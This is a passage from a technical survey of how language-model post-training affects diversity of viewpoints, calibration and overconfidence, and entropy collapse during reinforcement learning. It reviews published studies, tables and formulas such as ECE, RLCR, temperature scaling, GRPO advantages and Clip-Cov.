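The argument that post-training removes little besides errors also covers contested questions. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that a post-trained model puts into one long response much of the useful information that a base model spreads over many short ones. If so, comparing whole responses exaggerates the loss of diversity, because each post-trained response contains more information.

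One study compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended requests, with five responses to each. On the controversial questions, the chat model's responses shared about twice as many words with each other as the base model's did, and they were 11 times as long. A judge model rated the chat model's responses 4.78 out of 5 for helpfulness and the base model's 2.21. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides.

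To test whether useful content had disappeared, Lake and colleagues checked how much of each base-model response the chat model's response covered. Base-model responses containing something the chat model's response lacked tended to be unhelpful. They also gave the base model example answers and a summary of what the chat model had said. The base model's closest responses were then nearly as similar to the chat model's responses as those were to each other. Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training selects a useful part of what the base model can already produce.

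The argument is convincing for someone who reads a single response. A resident who asks whether to close the main street learns more from an answer that gives the arguments on both sides than from a simple yes. The test for missing content is less convincing, because the judge rated the helpfulness of whole responses. A short, one-sided response can score badly for those reasons and still contain an argument that the long response leaves out.

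Giving both sides in every answer is a failure in a simulated survey. If 100 simulated residents all reply that there are good points on both sides, the tally has no yes or no answers and the 60/40 split is lost. Forcing a choice doesn't help if the model then picks the same option every time, as text-davinci-003 nearly did. A model that writes balanced essays can therefore still give extreme results in a multiple-choice survey. A balanced essay doesn't show readers the split either, unless it states how many people hold each view. Lake and colleagues say that their study doesn't cover questions about identity or opinion surveys.

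Newer evidence on whether current models present the full range of views is less favourable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026), as cited by Grief-Albert and colleagues, found that post-trained models underrepresent the range of human viewpoints on open subjective questions. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), the same work also found that models which covered more viewpoints tended to be somewhat less politically neutral. A cautious, centrist answer does not necessarily include several views. Developers can train models directly to cover more views, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a single small model.

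### Training on distributions of answers

Spectrum Tuning, proposed by Sorensen and colleagues, applies ordinary next-token training to more than 90 tasks they collected, each with many valid outputs, such as survey answers, poems in a given form and draws from a random distribution. Each training example begins with a description of the task, followed by several outputs from the same source in random order. Only the outputs count toward the loss.

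When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so, as in SFT, the loss is lowest when its probabilities match the mix of outputs in the data. It can lower the loss on later outputs by adjusting to the earlier ones, for instance by predicting more conservative answers after several conservative ones. The same training therefore teaches it both to match a distribution and to adapt to a person. Training makes only one pass through the data, because repeated passes would encourage the model to memorise particular outputs.

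They trained three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven datasets from sources outside the training data. On a collection of international opinion questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergences from human answers were:

| Model | Spectrum Tuning | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.077 | 0.094 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.274 |
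| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.163 |

Spectrum Tuning was closer to the target than the base model in 10 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, equal in 10 and worse in one. This improvement is modest, but Spectrum Tuning also raised the probability given to valid answers from about half to above 90 percent. On 22 tasks where a program could check the outputs, Spectrum-tuned models given only a description produced an average of about 37 different valid outputs in 100 attempts, compared with 12 for instruction-tuned models and 6 for base models.

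The method replaces ordinary post-training rather than repairing its results. Models tuned with it were generally worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard ability tests, and they often ignored exact requirements such as a five-word limit. The benefit may also depend on how closely a new task resembles the training data. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that models trained to match distributions also match them, though imperfectly, on unseen examples from the same domain.

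Dierking and colleagues suggest keeping the reward and having the developer specify how often each view should appear. Training then maximises the usual KL-penalised objective while holding the model close to those shares. In theory, this changes the balance between views but leaves the RLHF optimum unchanged within each one. It also avoids the problem of multiple wordings, because the target applies to views rather than to individual responses. In their experiments, a judge model identified the view in each response, and training raised the reward on one value dimension while moving the balance of views on another closer to its target. The developer still has to choose the shares, which may depend on the population chosen, since a town can split 60/40 on a question when its country splits 30/70.

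## Overconfidence after post-training

Users can judge how far to trust a model's answer to a factual question from the spread of its probabilities. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, a careful user knows to check. Post-training often pushes the 0.6 towards 1 without making such answers more reliable.

### Measuring calibration

When a calibrated model gives answers with 70 percent confidence, 70 percent of them are correct. The most common measure of how far a model falls short of this is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Here is the calculation for 100 invented answers:

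| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.18. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. The model in the table got 63 answers right. If it had reported 63 percent confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers often report a second measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

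"Confidence" can mean several things. On a multiple-choice test, it is usually the probability the model assigns to the chosen option. For a short written answer, it can be the average probability of the tokens or the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. The generated text can also include a statement of confidence, such as "I'm 80 percent sure", which need not match any of the underlying probabilities.

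### What each objective rewards

Base models are trained to predict text with log loss, −log π(y|x), which SFT also uses. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and one answer is right for 60 percent of them and a second answer is right for the other 40 percent. The table shows the average log loss, and the average reward if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

| Probability on the likelier answer | Log loss (lower is better) | Right-or-wrong reward |
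|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.60 |

Suppose one answer to a question is right 60 percent of the time and another is right 40 percent of the time. Log loss is lowest when the model gives the likelier answer a probability of 0.6, because it heavily penalises giving a low probability to an answer that turns out to be right. The average reward, however, keeps rising until the model gives the likelier answer every time. A KL penalty only limits this shift. The two answers' average rewards differ by 0.2, so with a penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the likelier answer by exp(0.2/β). Starting from a calibrated 60/40 split, that answer ends up with 65 percent of the probability at β = 1 and 99 percent at β = 0.05.

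The concentrated model is also more accurate, right 60 percent of the time rather than 52. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes this as a trade-off in which a calibrated base model inevitably generates some falsehoods, and post-training reduces them but worsens calibration. Users lose the warning that the answer had a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

Common benchmarks also encourage overconfidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess on hard exam questions to improve their scores. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right raises the expected score.

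Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the log-loss argument from single tokens to whole answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70 percent probability on each question in a group, but is right on only 60 percent of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of those top answers would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss, and they assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. To make one, the model has to predict, before it writes the first token, how its probability will divide among possible answers. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but less so for a problem that takes many steps.

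Their more than 650 experiments mostly fit the theory. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, while instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In one Mistral family, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was optimised for something other than log loss.

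Written reasoning also disrupted calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. This happened on school mathematics with base models that reasoned first, because their most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the next.

### Multiple-choice tests before and after

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the problem widely known with two plots comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. Before post-training, confidence nearly matched accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074.

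*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found much larger errors in open models. It compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
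| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 32.7% | 37.7% | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Accuracy changed little in most pairs, so the rise in ECE comes mainly from higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40 percent to over 90 percent, while the largest Gemma's accuracy rose only from 35.0 to 36.2 percent. Hu and colleagues say the calibration errors grew by an order of magnitude, which is true of the Gemma models but not of Llama 3.1, whose error roughly tripled.

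Post-training can also make a model's answers more sensitive to how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing. A high probability under one wording may therefore be weak evidence of what the model would answer under another.

### Wrong answers with near-certainty

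Average errors can hide the most dangerous cases. Software that sends doubtful answers to a person for checking won't catch a wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 or more. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the Huang and colleagues who studied training objectives) counted such answers in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They asked the models 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works, always took the most likely next token, and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

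| Model | Wrong answers at 95% or above, base | Wrong answers at 95% or above, tuned | Error rate among such answers, base | Error rate among such answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

*The error rates are calculated from the published counts of right and wrong answers.*

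The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35 after post-training, partly because tuned models give far more answers with high confidence, including correct ones. But the error rate among confident answers also rose three- to tenfold. When base models were more than 95 percent confident, they were wrong about as often as that confidence implies, while tuned models were wrong in 10 to 25 percent of such cases.

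The exact multiples are unreliable because the paper's figures conflict. Qwen3 8B's confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 (35-fold) in the main results but from 92 to 924 (tenfold) in a later test. Mistral 7B's accuracy falls after tuning in the main results but rises on both datasets in a breakdown by dataset. Every version of the figures still shows a large increase in confident errors.

#### The chat template's share

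Since chat templates narrow a model's output, they could also account for some of the overconfidence. Huang and colleagues tested three tuned models with and without their templates:

| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

*Number of wrong answers with a probability of 95 percent or above.*

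The paper's introduction gives the remaining increase without the template as 4.1 to 6.0 times the base model's count, but this range leaves out Mistral, for which the table gives 13.7. The introduction also attributes the "vast majority" of the increase to the changed weights. However, removing the template eliminated about half of the added errors in Mistral, two-thirds in Qwen3 and 85 percent in Llama 3, so the weights and the template both contribute substantially. The comparison also isn't fully controlled, because the base models received two example questions with answers, while the prompt given for the tuned models without a template has none.

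#### Stages and layers

Confident errors increased at every stage of the Tülu 3 recipe, from 63 in the base model to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. Answers stayed at around three tokens throughout, so length can't explain the rise. SFT can increase confident errors even though it uses log loss, because log loss rewards calibration only on text like the training data. If the example answers confidently state facts that the model never learned, SFT can teach it to answer confidently even when it hasn't learned the answer.

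Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the network the confidence arises. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into token scores as if that layer were the last. In Mistral 7B, the gap between the top two scores stayed near zero through the first 85 percent of the layers and then grew to more than 4 points.

This shows where the confidence appears but not what post-training changed. The analysis included only answers that ended with a probability of at least 0.95, and correct answers and the base model's rare confident errors followed much the same path. The analysis is more informative about the correct answers the model missed. On obscure questions, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 in Mistral's vocabulary, so switching to the second most likely token would rarely help.

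The model's activations still carry some information about correctness after post-training. A simple classifier trained on Mistral's activations at a late-middle layer separated confident correct answers from confident errors with an AUROC of 0.78 for the base model and 0.79 after ten rounds of DPO. The output probabilities are less helpful, as discarding the least confident fifth of Mistral's high-confidence answers raised accuracy only from 74.6 to 77.7 percent.

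### Averaging the two models' weights

Mixing a tuned model with its base model can recover calibration without further training. Hu and colleagues did this by interpolating between the two sets of weights. The table shows the results for the largest Gemma model, where a share of 0 is the base model and 1 is the tuned model. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

| Share of the tuned model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval accuracy |
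|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.4% | 0.04 | 20.3% |
| 0.5 | 51.9% | 0.22 | 51.9% |
| 0.8 | 50.6% | 0.31 | 75.6% |
| 0.9 | 49.8% | 0.34 | 77.6% |
| 1 | 47.8% | 0.48 | 80.6% |

The half-and-half mixture answered more exam questions correctly than either original and had less than half of the tuned model's calibration error. Hu and colleagues argue from this that calibration and ability don't have to conflict. That holds for exam questions, but the same mixture lost over a third of the tuned model's score for following instructions. A share of 0.9 is a better compromise for this model, but not for every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the calibration error on a set of reasoning tasks from 0.198 to 0.074 but also lowered IFEval accuracy from 73.0 to 39.2 percent.

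Mixing also restored some diversity. On NoveltyBench, some mixtures of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma gave answers that were both more varied and highly useful. On SimBench, which tests how well models predict the distribution of people's answers, the best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base model.

Mixing the base model back in could make a tuned model much less safe. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output where higher scores are safer, the tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 86.4 and its base model 43.2. Mixing in 10 percent of the base model lowered the score to 58.2, and the half-and-half mixture scored 43.3. Hu and colleagues say that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download, but a developer replacing a tuned assistant with a mixture would compare it with the tuned model, which is much safer. Their claim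 also doesn't quite hold for Qwen2.5 7B, where all nine mixtures scored one to three points below the base model.

### Limiting the margin in DPO

Huang and colleagues propose changing the training objective instead. Their version of DPO stops rewarding a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses once the gap reaches a ceiling. After the gap is multiplied by β, the ceiling is at most 3.8, and it is lower for prompts where the reference model is uncertain.

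Mistral 7B was trained with standard DPO and with a bounded version of it, for ten passes over the same preference data. The main result, 35.3 percent fewer confident errors with the bounded version, comes from the eighth pass, when standard DPO had 2,409 such errors and the bounded version had 1,559. After one pass the reduction was 2.4 percent. The model already had 1,615 confident errors before this training began, so the bounded version mostly prevented new errors and removed few old ones. It also kept accuracy at 47.6 percent, while standard DPO's fell to 43.8 percent. Its calibration error still rose, from 0.279 after the first pass to 0.332 after the eighth. The method is therefore a sensible safeguard for long training runs, but the model remains far more overconfident than its base version.

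### Rescaling the probabilities

Overconfidence may be only a problem of scale. If a model's probabilities are too extreme but still in the right order, temperature scaling can make them less extreme after training. It applies the temperature that minimises log loss on questions with known answers. For example, if a model gives one of two options 99 percent but is right only 70 percent of the time, a temperature of about 5.4 lowers the 99 percent to 70. The top option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

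In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested temperature scaling on four post-trained models. In one test they chose the temperature using multiple-choice questions like those in the evaluation, and in the other they used Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature from matching questions | ECE, temperature from general instructions |
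|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

*The uncorrected figures are from the test with general instructions.*

The correction worked very well when the temperature was fitted on questions that matched the test questions, which supports the idea that much of the overconfidence is a problem of scale. When the temperature was fitted on general instructions from Alpaca, the correction made two of the four models worse. This is a severe test, because Alpaca differs from the exam questions in both format and subject, and a temperature fitted on other exam questions might transfer better. But an assistant receives every kind of question, and its developer can't choose a separate temperature for each.

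Temperature scaling also can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence. If a model gives both 99 percent, scaling might lower both to 70. The method works best when the model chooses from fixed options. Raising the temperature while the model writes free text changes the text itself and can produce new errors.

Jin and colleagues therefore prefer to fine-tune the model with an objective that raises entropy while maintaining performance on the training task. Training this way on general instructions lowered Tülu's ECE to 0.105 and Mistral's to 0.082, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8 to 51.6 percent. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method, which fine-tunes with a loss that includes calibration. That method reduced calibration error in the paper's own tests, but in tests by Jin and colleagues the ECE stayed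 at 0.17 or above on all four models.

### Confidence stated in words

People who use an assistant usually see its confidence only in phrases such as "I think" or "certainly", or as a percentage if they ask for one. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested such percentages in models trained with human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on three sets of factual questions. The stated percentages were usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. This suggests that models keep some knowledge of their uncertainty after RLHF and can put it into words.

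*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), who found that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The paper also links RLHF to sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user. Both effects change the model's confidence without changing how likely the answer is to be right.

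Asking a model to admit doubt can also make it too cautious. When Huang and colleagues told a model to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident, it made only 5.6 percent fewer confident errors but gave over a third fewer correct answers.

Base models aren't naturally good at stating their confidence either. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the Qwen2.5-7B base model for an answer and a numerical confidence on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, which made many questions hard or impossible to answer from the text. The model's ECE was 0.53. The calibration base models learn from log loss therefore applies to the probabilities of their answers and doesn't automatically carry over to a percentage they write down.

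### Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

Damani and colleagues then trained the model to state its confidence accurately, using a method they call RLCR. RLCR keeps RLVR's right-or-wrong reward, but also has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 and subtracts a penalty for the mismatch:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. For an answer that is right 60 percent of the time, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 1 earns only 0.20. More generally, the best average reward for an answer that is right with probability p is p², which the model gets by stating p.

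A model that deliberately gives an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence avoids the penalty but earns 0, less than the average reward for any answer that has some chance of being right and is given with the right confidence. If log loss replaced the Brier score, the 60 percent answer would earn an average of −0.07 even with the right confidence, so the model would do better with the deliberately wrong answer.

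| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the task it was trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, it roughly halved the base model's calibration error, but the remaining error was still large. The RLVR model's ECE equaled its error rate on both sets of data, as would be expected if it always stated 100 percent confidence. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on both, so it was no better than chance for finding mistakes.

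Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning (RLVR) hurts calibration, but their results show this only on the six datasets other than HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, RLVR lowered calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose while confidence stayed near the maximum.

They also tried using the probability of the RLVR model's answer tokens as its confidence. The ECE was almost as bad, at 0.36, because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning and then repeats it with near-certainty. But on the training task, these probabilities still ranked the model's answers well, unlike the percentages it stated. Their AUROC was 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69.

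*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same idea and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. A simpler alternative is to reward a model for declining to answer. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 30 percent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that moderate rewards of this kind can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely lowering performance, especially in larger models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cautions that a reward like RLCR's provides the right incentive but can't guarantee calibration in use, so developers still need to check calibration on new data.

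RLCR also does not stop the model from concentrating its probability on one answer. Its reward is still highest when the model always gives the most likely answer, so a model that maximized it would answer "Canberra" every time and add that it is 60 percent sure. A user could tell from the percentage that the answer may be wrong, but not from sampling ten answers and checking whether they agree, because all ten would be the same.

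## Exploration during reinforcement learning

In RLVR, the model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the attempts that pass the check more likely. Training can therefore reinforce only solutions that the model samples, and identical attempts give the algorithm no information about how to improve. Exploration means sampling less familiar solutions. Researchers usually track it through policy entropy, the model's average token entropy during training, which tends to fall quickly. *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many common algorithms reduce policy entropy as a normal part of training.

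### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the algorithm in most of these experiments. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, gives each a reward r, and converts the rewards into advantages:

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

It then changes the model's weights to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

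If 4 of 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a correct answer gets more weight when correct answers are rare. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including tokens that did not affect the result.

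When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. For a problem that the model solves 99 percent of the time, this happens with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85 percent, and the same is true for a problem it solves 1 percent of the time. The probability is 19 percent at a success rate of 90 percent, and close to zero at 50 percent. Most of the training signal therefore comes from problems of medium difficulty, which become rarer as the model improves.

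Sixteen different wrong answers to a problem are as uninformative as sixteen identical ones, so variety helps only if some answers succeed and others fail. Many training runs discard groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, which avoids wasted updates but doesn't help the model solve the hard problems where every answer was wrong.

### Why entropy falls

The softmax function makes it possible to calculate how an update changes entropy. Let pₐ be the probability of token a at some point in the text, and let Δzₐ be the change in its score. For small changes,

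ΔH ≈ −Σ pₐ (log pₐ + H) Δzₐ.

Since H is minus the average of log p, the bracket is the amount by which a token's log-probability exceeds the average. That makes the sum a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz).

Entropy falls when an update mostly raises the scores of tokens that were already likely.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, apply this to two training rules. An ordinary policy gradient with learning rate η changes each score by ηpₐAₐ. A natural policy gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the output distribution, changes it by ηAₐ. In the second case,

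ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, A),

so entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages.

Suppose a model chooses between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the correct one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. Their log-probabilities differ by 2.2, and their advantages (here just reward minus average reward) differ by 1. With two options, the covariance is the product of the probabilities and these differences, or 0.9 × 0.1 × 2.2 × 1 ≈ 0.2. If the common option is correct, an update lowers entropy by about 0.2η. If the rare option is correct, the difference in advantages changes sign and entropy rises by the same amount. Entropy keeps rising only until the correct option passes 50 percent, after which further updates lower it.

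Real training uses samples instead of exact averages. In *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) derive the effect of a single sampled token on entropy under the ordinary policy gradient. In the same example, sampling the common option with an advantage of 1 lowers entropy by about 0.04η, while sampling the rare option with the same advantage raises it by 0.36η. They argue that collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse because the model samples likely tokens more often.

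That can't be the whole explanation. The common option appears nine times as often, but each appearance has one-ninth of the effect, so with equal advantages the effects of the two options cancel on average. Apart from sampling noise, entropy falls because likely tokens also tend to have higher advantages, as expected with a well-calibrated base model, whose likelier answers are more often right.

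The evidence for the covariance rule is strong, even though its derivation assumes that each token in each context has its own adjustable score, which is not true of any neural network. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive and closely tracked the fall in entropy. It was larger on easy problems than on hard ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) later compared 44 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from 11 training runs. The rule correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7 percent in the size of the change.

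A very small share of tokens has most of the influence on entropy. At the first training step, Cui and colleagues measured an average covariance of 0.003 across all tokens and 5.65 among the top 0.02 percent. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that high entropy often occurs at words that determine or connect logical steps. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that updates that raised entropy often involved words such as "first", "that" and "step", where the text could continue in many ways, while updates that lowered it often involved set phrases near the answer.

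### Accuracy as a function of entropy

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to accuracy R and policy entropy H during training:

R = −a·exp(H) + b.

Under the formula, accuracy rises linearly as the branching factor exp(H), the effective number of next tokens, falls. The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. With invented values of a = 30 and b = 75, a model scores 25.5 percent at an entropy of 0.5 and 43.5 percent at 0.05. Reducing entropy from 0.05 to zero adds only 1.5 points, which brings accuracy to its ceiling of 45 percent.

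The fit covered 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. None of the runs had an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. Runs with three different training algorithms followed the same curve.

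This makes the formula useful for forecasting a run, but it doesn't show that accuracy can rise only if entropy falls. In nearly any successful run, accuracy rises, entropy falls and both level off, so a smooth curve will connect them even if neither causes the other. Cui and colleagues say the relationship may not be universal, since other researchers saw different patterns with other starting models or with training data from other sources. The ceiling on accuracy also applies only if nobody intervenes to control entropy.

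### Restraining a few tokens

The traditional way to maintain entropy is to add a reward for it. Cui and colleagues found this reward hard to tune. Coefficients of 0.001 and below had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not outperform other methods. A KL penalty towards the reference model also stabilised entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov therefore limit updates only for tokens with unusually high covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a random sample of these tokens out of the update. With the published settings, it removes about 2 in every 10,000 tokens. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest covariance in the update but penalises changes to their probabilities. It affects 2 in every 1,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2 in every 10,000 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

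| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 38.6 |
| with clip-higher | 18.1 | 11.5 | 38.8 |
| with Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 40.4 |
| with KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 45.8 |
| with clip-higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 47.2 |
| with Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 50.3 |
| with KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 52.2 |

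*Accuracy in percent. AIME is an American mathematics competition. Clip-higher is an older technique that raises a limit on how fast tokens can become more likely.*

After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. Accuracy improved much more for the bigger model, perhaps because it had more unused ability to discover. Clip-Cov did slightly worse than GRPO on AMC, one of the seven tests, at both model sizes, although Cui and colleagues report improvements on every test. The published averages also differ from the plain means of the seven scores. By plain means, Clip-Cov beats KL-Cov on the smaller model, though both still beat GRPO.

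Even so, they found no relationship between accuracy and the entropy level an intervention maintained. Preventing collapse seemed to help, but more entropy wasn't always better. *Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization* (2025), which varies the sampling temperature to hold entropy at a chosen level, reports that performance rises and then falls as that level increases.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, directly balance the updates that raise entropy against those that lower it. They estimate how much each token's update will change entropy, then rescale both groups so that the totals match. If the decreases add up to 3 units and the increases to 1, the method multiplies the decreases by 0.5 and the increases by 1.5, so that each group totals 1.5.

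### Clipping and rare tokens

GRPO normally reuses each batch of answers for several updates. To keep the model from moving too far on old samples, it compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it. The ratio of the two is ρ. The contribution of a token to the objective is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. The usual value of ε is 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20 percent more likely, it stops contributing to the update. A token with a negative advantage stops once it has become 20 percent less likely.

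The upper limit restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't become 20 percent more likely, so it never reaches the limit. A token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. If ten batches in a row raise the rare token to the limit, it ends at about 0.06. Clip-higher raises the limit from 1.2 to 1.28, and the same ten batches take the token to about 0.12. A good but unusual step can then become common before training settles on another.

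Loosening the lower limit has the opposite effect, because it lets training reduce the probability of unlikely tokens in failed answers faster. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it. Xu and colleagues confirmed part of the mechanism by adding up the estimated effects of the token updates that the limits had blocked. Updates blocked by the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, while those blocked by the lower limit would mostly have reduced it.

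Clipping isn't the underlying cause of collapse, though. When Xu and colleagues ran GRPO with a single update per batch, ρ was always 1 and the limits never applied, but entropy still fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, most of it within 50 steps. One drawback of clip-higher is that it sets no target for entropy. In the runs by Cui and colleagues, clip-higher became unstable late in training, and accuracy levelled off and then declined.

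### Accuracy gains without entropy loss

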